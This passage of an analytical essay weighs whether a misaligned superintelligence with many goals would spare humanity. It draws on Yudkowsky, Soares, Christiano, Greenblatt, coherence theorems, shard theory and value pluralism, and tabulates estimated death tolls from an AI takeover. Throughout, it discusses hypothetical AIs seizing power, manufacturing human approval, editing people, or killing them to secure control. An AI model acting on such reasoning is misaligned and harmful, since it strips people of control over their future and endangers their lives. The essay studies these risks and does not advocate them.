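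Suppose *D* counts health and comfort but leaves out freedom. Within the budget for people, the AI is then optimising an incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that it will reduce freedom to its minimum if freedom uses resources that could provide a little more comfort. So an AI can have several goals, including one about people, and still cause the same problem as a missing goal, on a smaller scale.

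Their most extreme example is an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which finds the best possible day and repeats it for ever. (Whether losing one component destroys almost all the value is a separate dispute about the fragility of value.) They don't think this is likely, because engineers who could instil everything but novelty could probably also stop the AI before they had finished instilling its values.

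In a more typical example, an AI acquires something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, and observers are pleased by how humane it seems. When it becomes a superintelligence, it preserves humanity but edits it to be more agreeable. Human conservationists might do much the same to nature. Given the chance, many would get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat other animals alive.

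Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine that an AI does pick up a goal that sounds right, "free people getting what they want", as one among millions. It could still interpret the goal in many ways:

- It grants any wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, without safeguards, and humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It separates people so that they can't kill each other, then grants their wishes, and all but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives.
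- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies every apparent preference, including those for spite and revenge.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they come to resent them.
- It counts almost all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them there, and the first person to master the system becomes dictator until the stars die out.

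These are illustrations, not forecasts. Some are worse than others, and many people would prefer some of them to extinction. In most of them, the AI fixes its interpretation at the start and never checks whether people like the result, as Christiano's ordinary helper would. An AI that wanted people's continuing agreement, and understood them well, would avoid most of these outcomes without having exactly the right theory of human welfare. So the range of goals that would suffice is wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, though the AI would still have to want agreement it hadn't manufactured.

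One participant in the 2022 exchange distinguished two senses of caring in "exactly the right way". In the first, the AI's goal must be so precise that even the plan that scores highest by it, out of all possible plans, is good for people. In the second, a good outcome depends on many details of how the AI's concern for people influences its decisions. The participant thought the first requirement was hopeless but unnecessary, because realistic agents wouldn't search for plans that exploit flaws in their own values. The second might be necessary and very hard to meet. The example of the endlessly repeated day assumes an AI that searches for the single best plan, while the list of wishes and small worlds mostly illustrates the second requirement.

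Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's other goals would distort any small goal about people. If it wants people to survive and wants its surroundings to be predictable, it has a reason to make people predictable. This problem is separate from the earlier worry that goals would be alike because they had the same origin in training. Even goals with separate origins can interfere with each other, because they affect the same people. Having more goals therefore makes a benign goal more likely to appear but less likely to have its intended effect. If an AI has one benign goal and 999 others, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of distorting it, the benign goal stays intact in only 37 per cent of cases.

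Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have a goal that refers to people and to what they are trying to achieve, or would be trying to achieve if they knew more. Developers then wouldn't have to list every human value and weight each one correctly, but the AI would still need the right idea of who counts as people and of what they are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that present training methods could reliably instil such a goal, especially when companies are racing each other.

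They say that even if everything went right, an AI whose care for people had a weight of only a millionth or a billionth among its goals might leave people in a "terrarium". They regard the loss of everything outside it as a cosmic tragedy. Christiano also called an AI takeover a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

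An AI that cared nothing for people could still gain something by sparing them. The most familiar possibility is trade. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both benefit from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes both sides go on existing, and doesn't show that people can produce more with the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. During a takeover, a weaker AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt also considers the possibility that the AI might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers reward mercy. Soares considers it possible that an AI would store copies of human minds to sell to aliens, but thinks that relying on the charity of aliens is a sign of having run out of better plans. These are all reasons to care for people as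 a means, so they would protect people only while the AI expected to gain from sparing them.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Several participants in the debate have put numbers on what would happen if misaligned AIs took over.

| Who | When | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt | Before the 2025 notes, lowered from higher figures | 40% that more than half of people die, 20% that more than 99% do |
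| Greenblatt | 2025 | About half of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in 2023 Soares said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence in the argument that an AI's slight care for people wouldn't save them, and wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent. He also accepted that it might mislead people to say everyone would die without mentioning that an AI could store their minds and run them again later, though he didn't find this very comforting.

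These numbers measure different things. A 50 per cent chance that billions die is compatible with many average death tolls, and with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, a great many people could still die in the other 75 per cent of cases. Greenblatt's definition of death also includes being changed by an AI, without informed consent, into an extremely different person, so he would count most of the edited humans in the supplement as dead.

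Greenblatt explains his figure in his notes. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, including any that came from expecting others to compensate them for it. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing each other, or might never get round to such a minor priority. That gives about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motivation, with a weight above one in a thousand, and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly.

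After these adjustments, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because killing people might help an AI win or keep power. He adds an 8 per cent chance that AIs actively want to kill many people or do something equivalent to them, with extinction in half of those cases.

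Slight care helps with only the first of these dangers. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive might still release a pandemic if that raised its chance of winning by 1 per cent. Christiano made a similar point about his own figure. He thought people were more likely to die in a war between AIs, in the takeover, or because of an AI's particular preferences than because an AI cared nothing for them. So many people could die even if the optimists are right that an AI with many goals would rarely be indifferent to them.

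A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would have any such motivation at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with only about 1 percentage point of that coming from preferences acquired in training. The commenter reasoned that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably also have prevented the takeover. A takeover would indeed be evidence of bad training, but the argument is less convincing for an AI with many goals, since training could get some of them right and others badly wrong.

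Another response to Greenblatt put expected deaths given a takeover at around 89 per cent, partly because a misaligned AI might not weigh trade-offs so calmly. For example, it could make a discovery in physics that overturned its whole understanding of the world, and then try to kill everyone despite great loss and risk to itself. All these estimates are guesses about systems that don't yet exist. They differ mostly because of different views about how an AI's motivation would form, and calculating the value of sunlight can't settle that disagreement.

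Greenblatt doubts that the gap should change what anyone does, and Christiano thought that a 50 per cent chance of death was practically as alarming as 95 per cent. One critic worried that people would take this to mean a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a small utopia. Christiano agreed that survival wouldn't imply a utopia. The survivors would have no control over the future, and an AI that kept them alive might have preferences about them that outweighed their own.

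## Would many goals stay many? What theories of agency say

An AI with many goals might spare people because one of those goals gives it a reason to, but only if it keeps that goal. A capable AI might combine its goals into a single utility function, or think them over and drop some. Theorists disagree about how likely either change is.

"Merging" goals can refer to two changes. In the first, the AI comes to rank every outcome on one scale, and each of its old goals still counts towards the score. An AI that maximises *X* + *wV*, where *V* is how well people fare, has merged its goals in this sense and still cares about people. In the second, the AI replaces its goals with fewer and simpler ones, and its concern for people could disappear. A proof that capable agents maximise a utility function would establish only the first kind of merging.

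### The coherence argument

The usual reason to expect an AI's goals to merge is that an agent without a utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose an AI with three goals controls a valley. It can leave the valley to the villagers who live there, cover it with solar panels or turn it into a nature reserve, and its goals rank these options differently.

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
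|---|---|---|---|
| People | Village | Solar farm | Reserve |
| Energy | Solar farm | Reserve | Village |
| Nature | Reserve | Village | Solar farm |

The AI compares two options at a time and prefers the one that better serves two of its three goals. It therefore prefers the village to the solar farm, the solar farm to the reserve, and the reserve to the village. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory.

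Now suppose a trader can change the plan for the valley and charges one coin for each change. The AI starts with the village. It pays a coin to switch to the reserve, another to switch to the solar farm, and a third to switch back to the village. It now has the plan it started with and three fewer coins. This is a *money pump*, and a hundred rounds would cost the AI 300 coins. According to the coherence argument, a capable AI would not accept such losses, so its preferences would come to fit a utility function.

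The AI can stop the losses by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it reverses its preference for the reserve over the village, the village comes first. If it reverses its preference for the village over the solar farm, the solar farm comes first and the village last. If it reverses its preference for the solar farm over the reserve, the reserve comes first. Each change stops the trader equally well, but only the first lets the villagers stay. So even if the coherence argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a ranking that is good or bad for people.

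### Could a capable AI stay inconsistent?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) splits the argument into three premises and rejects them all. The premises are that a money pump threatens any agent that breaks any of the four axioms, that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps, and that it is useful to know that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility.

The first premise fails because a strict ranking of goals violates the continuity axiom, and nobody has found a money pump that exploits this violation. An AI that put people's safety strictly first would pay a penny to remove a risk of disaster, whether the risk was 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. That might be foolish, but the AI gets a little safety for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI could therefore be immune to every known money pump and still rank people's safety above all its other goals,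 instead of weighing it against them.

Against the second premise, Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, like the AI in the valley, and can also end up with circular preferences. These boards survive in highly competitive markets, presumably because few people exploit their circular preferences or because voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. To exploit an AI, a trader would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the things it wanted. Someone determined to cheat the AI could also lie to it or threaten it, and this would work just as well if its preferences were perfectly consistent.

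Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about financial markets, for example. Working out expected utilities over a detailed description of the world takes more computation than any machine could do. Some evidence suggests that people break the axioms more often than many animals do, perhaps because people draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. An AI with many goals would have the same difficulty.

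An AI might not even want a consistent successor. Suppose the AI in the valley builds one that ranks the village first. The successor will give up resources to replace a reserve with a village. The first AI prefers the reserve, so by the first AI's standards, the successor is using resources to make things worse.

Bales does accept the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation would push AIs towards consistency, mainly in situations that they often face and where somebody might really exploit them. This seems right, but it does little to help predict what an AI would do with a chance to take over the world. The AI would probably never have been in that situation before, so nothing would have forced it to make the relevant preferences consistent.

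The third premise fails because every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to be the victim of a money pump, but perhaps it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted every time. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what is in its utility function. The argument for a paperclip maximiser therefore needs the further assumption that AIs will have simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute, and this doesn't follow from the axioms.

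### Agents that leave some options unranked

An agent can also lack a utility function because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. For example, an AI might have one goal about people and one about paperclips, and prefer one option to another only if the first is better for one goal and no worse for the other.

| Option | Score for people | Score for paperclips |
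|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

The AI prefers A+ to A. It has no preference between A and B, because B is better for people and worse for paperclips. It also has no preference between A+ and B, so it doesn't consider A and B equally good. If it did, it would have to prefer A+ to B, since it prefers A+ to A.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth modelled such an agent as a committee. Each member, or *subagent*, has its own utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. A market works similarly, because traders exchange goods only when both sides expect to gain. A market as a whole can lack a utility function even if outsiders have no way to extract free money from it.

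The choice of a committee with vetoes depends on where it starts, so the AI keeps whichever of B and A+ it already has. This could be much better for people than a weighted sum, under which a goal with a weight of one millionth may lose every conflict. A goal with a veto never loses what it already has, so people would keep at least what they had when the AI took charge, as measured by the AI. But the paperclip goal has a veto too. If people started with almost nothing, the AI would refuse to give up even one paperclip to help them.

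Unranked options seem to allow another kind of money pump. An AI that accepts every swap it has no preference against could trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up worse off by both goals. Wentworth's committee avoids this by refusing the first swap. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a more permissive rule, under which the AI never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The AI can then take B, but it will refuse A afterwards because it has already given up A+. This avoids the loss without requiring the AI to rank B against A+ or A.

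Bales suspects that there is a successful money pump for completeness for his purpose, which is to predict behaviour. Thornley was asking whether an AI would really decide by maximising expected utility. Both could be right, because once an AI that follows Thornley's rule has taken B, it turns down A just as it would if it preferred B.

### What a committee gains by merging

Wentworth later doubted that such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members could often do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

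Suppose the AI will get one of two opportunities, with equal probability. One would raise the score for people by 6 and lower the score for paperclips by 1. The other would do the reverse. If each goal has a veto, the AI refuses whichever one comes. If it commits beforehand to accepting either, each score rises by 2.5 on average (half of 6 minus half of 1). The commitment is better for both goals, and an AI that makes enough commitments of this kind ends up acting as if it maximised a weighted sum of the scores.

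Thornley's rule doesn't answer this argument, because it protects an agent from certain losses but not from missing possible gains. A better reply is that the argument works only if the AI foresees its opportunities and can bind itself. Without a binding commitment, its goal about people would give it a reason to back out if the second opportunity came. An AI that could rewrite itself might find such commitments easy, so the argument is strongest for the most capable AIs.

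The AI agrees to a merger of this kind only if its goal about people does better on average, which makes the merger less alarming for people than it may sound. But people lose their guarantee. If their score starts at 1, the commitment gives them an even chance of 7 or 0. An AI whose goal about people is linear accepts, because the average is 3.5. If 0 means that everyone dies, most people would rather have kept the veto. An AI that scored human welfare by its logarithm would also refuse, since zero is infinitely bad by that measure.

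All this assumes that the goal about people started with a veto. A slight preference left over from training might not have one, and the AI could then merge its other goals without giving people anything in return.

### Values that depend on the situation

Each committee member always wants the same things. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) proposed a different account in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They argued that reward makes the thoughts and habits that led to it stronger in similar situations, rather than instilling a goal of getting reward. A small child who reaches for juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when there is some nearby. Pope and Turner called the resulting influence on decisions a *shard*. A mind has many shards, each active only in some situations.

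If AIs learn values in this way, describing an AI's concern for people with a single weight could be misleading. It might give people a weight of 0.3 when talking to somebody and zero when scheduling mining machines. The average would be well above one millionth, but the mine could still destroy the village. Similarly, an AI could be obsessed with paperclips inside a factory and have no interest in them anywhere else.

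Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a similar account of living things. Natural selection gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms that rule out bad actions before they do harm, rather than a single utility function that measures survival and reproduction. Heylighen calls these mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Different selectors take over as conditions change, so a person eats freely when hungry and remembers wanting to lose weight when less hungry.

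Heylighen regards this inconsistency as "not a bug, but a feature". When one selector favours an extreme course of action, others counteract it, and the animal can adapt to events it couldn't have predicted. He thinks any truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility, and that language models already have some of it because they learn from texts that express many different values.

He also argues that a strict maximiser could never work in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Minds cope by considering only what seems relevant, which they judge by their values.

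This shows that no agent can check every plan, but not that an agent needs many final goals. The program AlphaZero can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) describes how it was given only the rules of chess and learned within a few hours of playing against itself that keeping the queen usually helps it win. It still sacrifices the queen whenever that wins the game. AlphaZero has many rules of thumb about what is relevant, and they all serve one final goal.

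Heylighen concludes that we can dismiss scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity. He expects that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible step. He may be right about that, but an indifferent AI is dangerous mainly because it might take the land and energy that people need, and human writing is full of plans to take such resources from other people and from animals. He also says that organisms with a great many selectors compete for resources and fight for dominance. His optimism therefore depends on his claim that AIs have no drive to maintain themselves, rather than on their having many values.

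### Would reflection simplify an AI's values?

Values that start as a collection of habits might later become more unified. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described how an agent could come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main human example is utilitarianism. Someone who dislikes cruelty, theft and broken promises might decide that all three are wrong because they reduce welfare. They might then accept breaking a promise when doing so increases welfare, and regard their old discomfort about it as a mistake.

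This is merging in the second sense, since the broader value can overrule the ones it grew out of. Suppose training has taught an AI not to lie to users, to look after patients and to keep children safe. "Make people's lives go well" would explain all three values, but so would "do what earns people's approval". The two principles might lead to the same action in every case the AI met in training, and to different actions once the AI is powerful enough to manufacture approval. Merging could therefore replace many separate values about people with a single value that is dangerous to them.

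An agent can also decline to systematise its values. Ngo recognised a trade-off between having simple values and preserving existing ones, and many people who understand utilitarianism still keep their promises. Minds can differ in how much they prefer simplicity, so an AI's preference for it would depend on its training.

### How an agent could learn a final goal

Petersen begins with an argument, going back to David Hume, that appears to show that nobody can learn a final goal. An agent that changes a goal for a reason must be judging it by some further standard, and that standard seems to have been the real final goal all along. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning.

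Petersen answers that a final goal can be vague, and an agent can learn it by making it more precise. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, perhaps always wanted to be happy and learned late what that involved. The standard for such learning is *coherence*. The agent adjusts its beliefs and desires, any of which it may revise, until they support each other as well as possible. Planning the tables at a wedding is similar, because moving one guest to better company may make another table worse.

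Petersen's main example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives, but Petersen's version has three.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia wins by 20 to 19 if the scores count equally. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The Raiffas worried about the decision because they thought one balance of the three goals would be better for them than another. Petersen takes this as a sign of a further, vaguer goal behind the three, something like happiness.

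He proposes building AIs the same way, with many simple goals that blend into a complex one. An AI that responds only to smiles could settle for fake ones. If it also responds to laughter, contented sighs, dancing, brain scans, people's own reports and the absence of coercion, faking all of them at once becomes harder, and the AI may discover that human happiness lies behind them all. Here a merger would be good for people, because the combined goal would be closer to what they care about than any of its parts.

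Nobody knows which simple goals, in which mixture, would blend into the right complex one. Petersen calls this the recipe problem. Finding the mixture by trial and error is dangerous, because the first error with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. Even if the signals on his list cohere, what they have in common might be something other than the intended goal, such as the brain state of a heavily drugged person who believes that nobody is forcing them to do anything.

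### Does an agent have to be unified?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that unity is part of being an agent. A person has conflicting desires but only one body, so they can't act on all of them at once. If the strongest desire simply won, the movement would be something that happened in the person, not something the person did. She thinks that to act, an agent needs a way of settling conflicts that it can regard as its own.

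Unity doesn't require a single goal. Korsgaard compares the self to a state with a constitution, which can act as one body even though its citizens disagree. On her view, an AI with thirty goals and a settled procedure for deciding between them could count as a unified agent. The pressure towards unity may also be weaker for an AI, since it can run many copies of itself and do many things at once. One copy could look after a village while others mined asteroids, though they would still have to decide which copy got any material that more than one wanted.

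Korsgaard also belongs to a tradition, going back to Kant, which holds that having a fully consistent policy for acting would make an agent moral. If that were true, an AI that unified its goals would come to respect people. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering in the world as possible could be perfectly coherent. The objection seems sound, and a paperclip maximiser, which needn't want anyone to suffer, could also be coherent without being moral.

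Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also tried to get from unity to ethics, but he started from an agent's unity over time. He uses Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

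An AI whose values depended on the situation could be in Hortense's position. While talking to people, it might foresee that it would ignore them when it ran the mine, and set up safeguards against its later decisions. While running the mine, it might remove those safeguards. This gives such an AI a reason to settle its conflicts for good, but the outcome could depend on which values were active when it had the chance to rewrite itself.

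Petersen then argues that software can copy and alter itself so easily that there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendants. In Petersen's view, shared goals connect an AI to both, and also to the people who designed it, so an AI working out a vague goal would look to what its designers meant by it. It would realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and that nobody can use paperclips in a world without people. Since its designers' goals are connected to everyone else's, it would end up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning.

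The backward step is the weak one. An AI has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because that helps to achieve them, but adopting its predecessors' goals doesn't help in the same way. People can learn exactly what their great-grandparents wanted for them and feel no desire to do it. The step is more plausible for an AI that is still unsure what its goal is and treats its designers' intentions as evidence. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and he accepted that the argument would not apply to an AI with a simple, precise goal.

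### Would a superintelligence question paperclips?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) doubted that an AI would keep even a simple goal once it became intelligent enough. They argued that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escapes human control must have *general* intelligence, matching or exceeding people in all relevant kinds of thinking. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill in reaching whatever goals one has. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and which goals are worth having. If a generally intelligent AI can work out that robbing a bank would help it win at Go, it should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters so much.

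Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could ask this question. But he argues that the AI would have to compare goals by its present standard, the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has.

He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its goal from its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

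Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes a similar reply. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them, because being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give it a motive to change that goal.

Häggström's argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and if anyone who learned them had to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI announced that killing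 is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

I think Häggström and Dung are right about an AI with one goal. But an AI with many goals can judge each goal by the others, and people may revise their ambitions so often because they can do the same. Müller and Cannon's prediction that an AI would question its goals is therefore more plausible for an AI with many goals, though the goal it questions may not be the one about paperclips.

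Whether the goal about people would survive depends on how the AI makes the decision. Suppose it has three goals that compete for the same resources, and drops a goal whenever the other two would do better without it. It could then drop any of the three, including the one about people. If it instead maximises a weighted sum of all three, it judges a change of goals by that sum, which includes the goal about people. Changing what it cares about wouldn't normally raise the sum, so it keeps even a very small concern for people. The exceptions are threats like the one in Häggström's story, and cases where the concern takes more effort to think about than it is worth to the AI.

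Häggström also credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing an AI's goals as a point that moves as the AI reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent agent must discover and obey the same morality. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, each drawing in the goals that start nearby. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a resting place where people still matter, but they would not have to give it exactly the right goals.

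## What value pluralism implies for people

Developers may not need to give an AI exactly the right goals, as long as they get close enough that people still matter to it. How close they must get depends partly on what human values are like. If people ultimately value only one thing, an AI either aims at it or doesn't, but if they value many things, an AI could share most of those values and lack a few. The future it made might then be slightly worse than the best one, or it might be worth almost nothing.

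### One value or several

*Monism* is the view that only one thing is good in itself. PhilPapers' *value pluralism* gives the example of hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself, and that knowledge and friendship are good only if they lead to pleasure. *Value pluralism* is the view that several things are good in themselves and do not reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known modern defender, thought that liberty and equality were both ultimate values, and that a society sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Even if it chooses rightly, it loses something, because extra equality doesn't replace the lost liberty.

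Monism is simpler than pluralism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, much of a monist's hard work is done once they have identified the one value, but monism may be too simple to fit our ethical lives. Pluralists have to explain how people can compare values that have nothing more basic in common.

In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) distinguishes pluralism from relativism because pluralists recognise rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can therefore value justice, love and knowledge, and still deny that a heap of paperclips is good in itself. Pluralism is also a view about what is good, not about how an agent works, so an AI could have thirty final goals that are all worthless.

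Two things are *incommensurable* if they "lack a common measure", as Ruth Chang (2013) puts it in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Philosophers disagree about how much this rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that for some philosophers, it means only that we can't say *how much* better one thing is than another. You might know that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but be unable to put a number on the difference. Joseph Raz used a stricter sense, in which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

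The *small-improvement argument*, which Chang defended in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is meant to show that two options can differ in value without either being better. Suppose you are choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so an accounting job that paid $500 a year more would be better than skydiving. But most people would find the choice as hard as before, so the two careers weren't equally good.

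Chang concluded that the careers are *on a par*, which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Raz would say that they can't be ranked at all. A monist could answer that one career really is better and we just can't tell which. That is hard to refute from a single case, since ignorance would make people hesitate in the same way. An AI designer who accepts the monist's answer will treat hard choices as gaps in the AI's knowledge, while one who follows Raz or Chang will expect some hard choices to remain however much the AI learns.

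### How much is lost if one value is missing?

Pluralism leaves open how several values combine into the worth of a whole future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He said he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something in charge valued that kind of variety.

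His main example was an early version of the AI that has every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, and so repeats the best possible day forever. In a second example, the AI values the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to reality, so it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. In a third, it values everything except conscious experience, so it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

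Yudkowsky later compared this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. The comparison holds only if values combine like the digits of a phone number, where one wrong digit is enough to make the call fail. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of four equally important values. Its overall worth could be the average of the scores, their product or their geometric mean (the fourth root of the product).

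| How the values combine | One missing | One at 10%, the rest full | All four at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75% | 78% | 90% |
| Product | 0% | 10% | 66% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 56% | 90% |

Suppose people have four equally important values and an AI ignores one of them. The total falls to zero if the values multiply, but only by a quarter if they add up. In the additive case the loss can be smaller still, because the AI has more resources for the other three values. With square-root returns on each value, people would still get about 87 per cent of the best possible total.

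Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because they concern values that multiply one another. A friendship that nobody experiences seems to be worth little or nothing, so consciousness multiplies the value of goods like friendship and discovery rather than adding to it. Novelty works similarly. If each repetition of a perfect day is worth half as much as the one before, repeating it for ever is worth only as much as two perfect days (1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2). Other values are closer to additive. A future without music would be poorer, but its friendships would be worth just as much. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that some losses would destroy all value and others wouldn't.

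Chang has suggested another way for values to interact, in which a life with more pleasure and no less of anything else might be worse overall because it is unbalanced. If so, an AI with the right list of values, which knew that each was good, could still do harm by increasing one of them too far.

Yudkowsky also considered the objection that any intelligent agent would acquire something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new can't learn. He replied that most maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then keep repeating the best option they had found. An AI might need to try many designs for a paperclip factory, but once it was confident that it had the best one, it would have no reason to want variety. This reply seems right, because curiosity that is only a means to an end stops when it no longer serves that end, much as care for people does when it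 is only a means.

### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

Having a slightly wrong version of a value is a different problem from lacking it. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Katja Grace for the point that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific ways of being "slightly different" from human values. Each example removes a value entirely, so we can't infer from them that every small error would be just as bad.

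Even when values multiply, an AI can misjudge their relative importance without losing most of the possible value. Suppose people value two things, and the worth of a future is the square root of the product of the resources each receives. The best future gives each half of the resources. An AI that divides them 60 to 40 achieves 98 per cent of the best result, and one that divides them 90 to 10 achieves 60 per cent. An AI loses everything only if it gives one of the two nothing, so Grace's doubt is justified in this example.

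Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed more than his examples support. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you start with an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begin to mutate it, the value of what an AI creates falls rapidly. The error here is in the AI's idea of happiness, not in the weight it gives to happiness.

According to Carlsmith, the nearest thing to a formal argument for this broader claim comes from *extremal Goodhart*, a version of the principle that a measure stops being reliable when somebody optimises it. Two measures of happiness might agree about every situation people have ever been in, but a superintelligence would search far beyond those situations, where the measures may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, a world's score on the wrong measure gives no information about its score on the right one. Even a world with the highest possible score on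 the wrong measure can then be expected to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless.

Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander's point that most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people developed all of them to fit the same ordinary cases. But if you pushed each system to its limit, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious moralist might have everyone singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

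As Carlsmith says, the argument isn't conclusive. It assumes that the correlation disappears completely, and somebody would have to explain when and why that happens. In the example with two resources, the correlation never disappears completely, because the AI's measure and people's measure both fall to zero if either resource runs out. The risk is greater when an AI can create things that nobody considered when training it, such as minds built to register as happy.

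### Would other people's values pass the test?

If very small differences in values were enough to ruin a future, the differences between people's values would ruin it too. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people lived inside machines that gave them perfect illusions. Yudkowsky used both outcomes to illustrate the loss of all value, so by that standard a future shaped by those friends' values would be as bad as one shaped by a paperclip maximiser.

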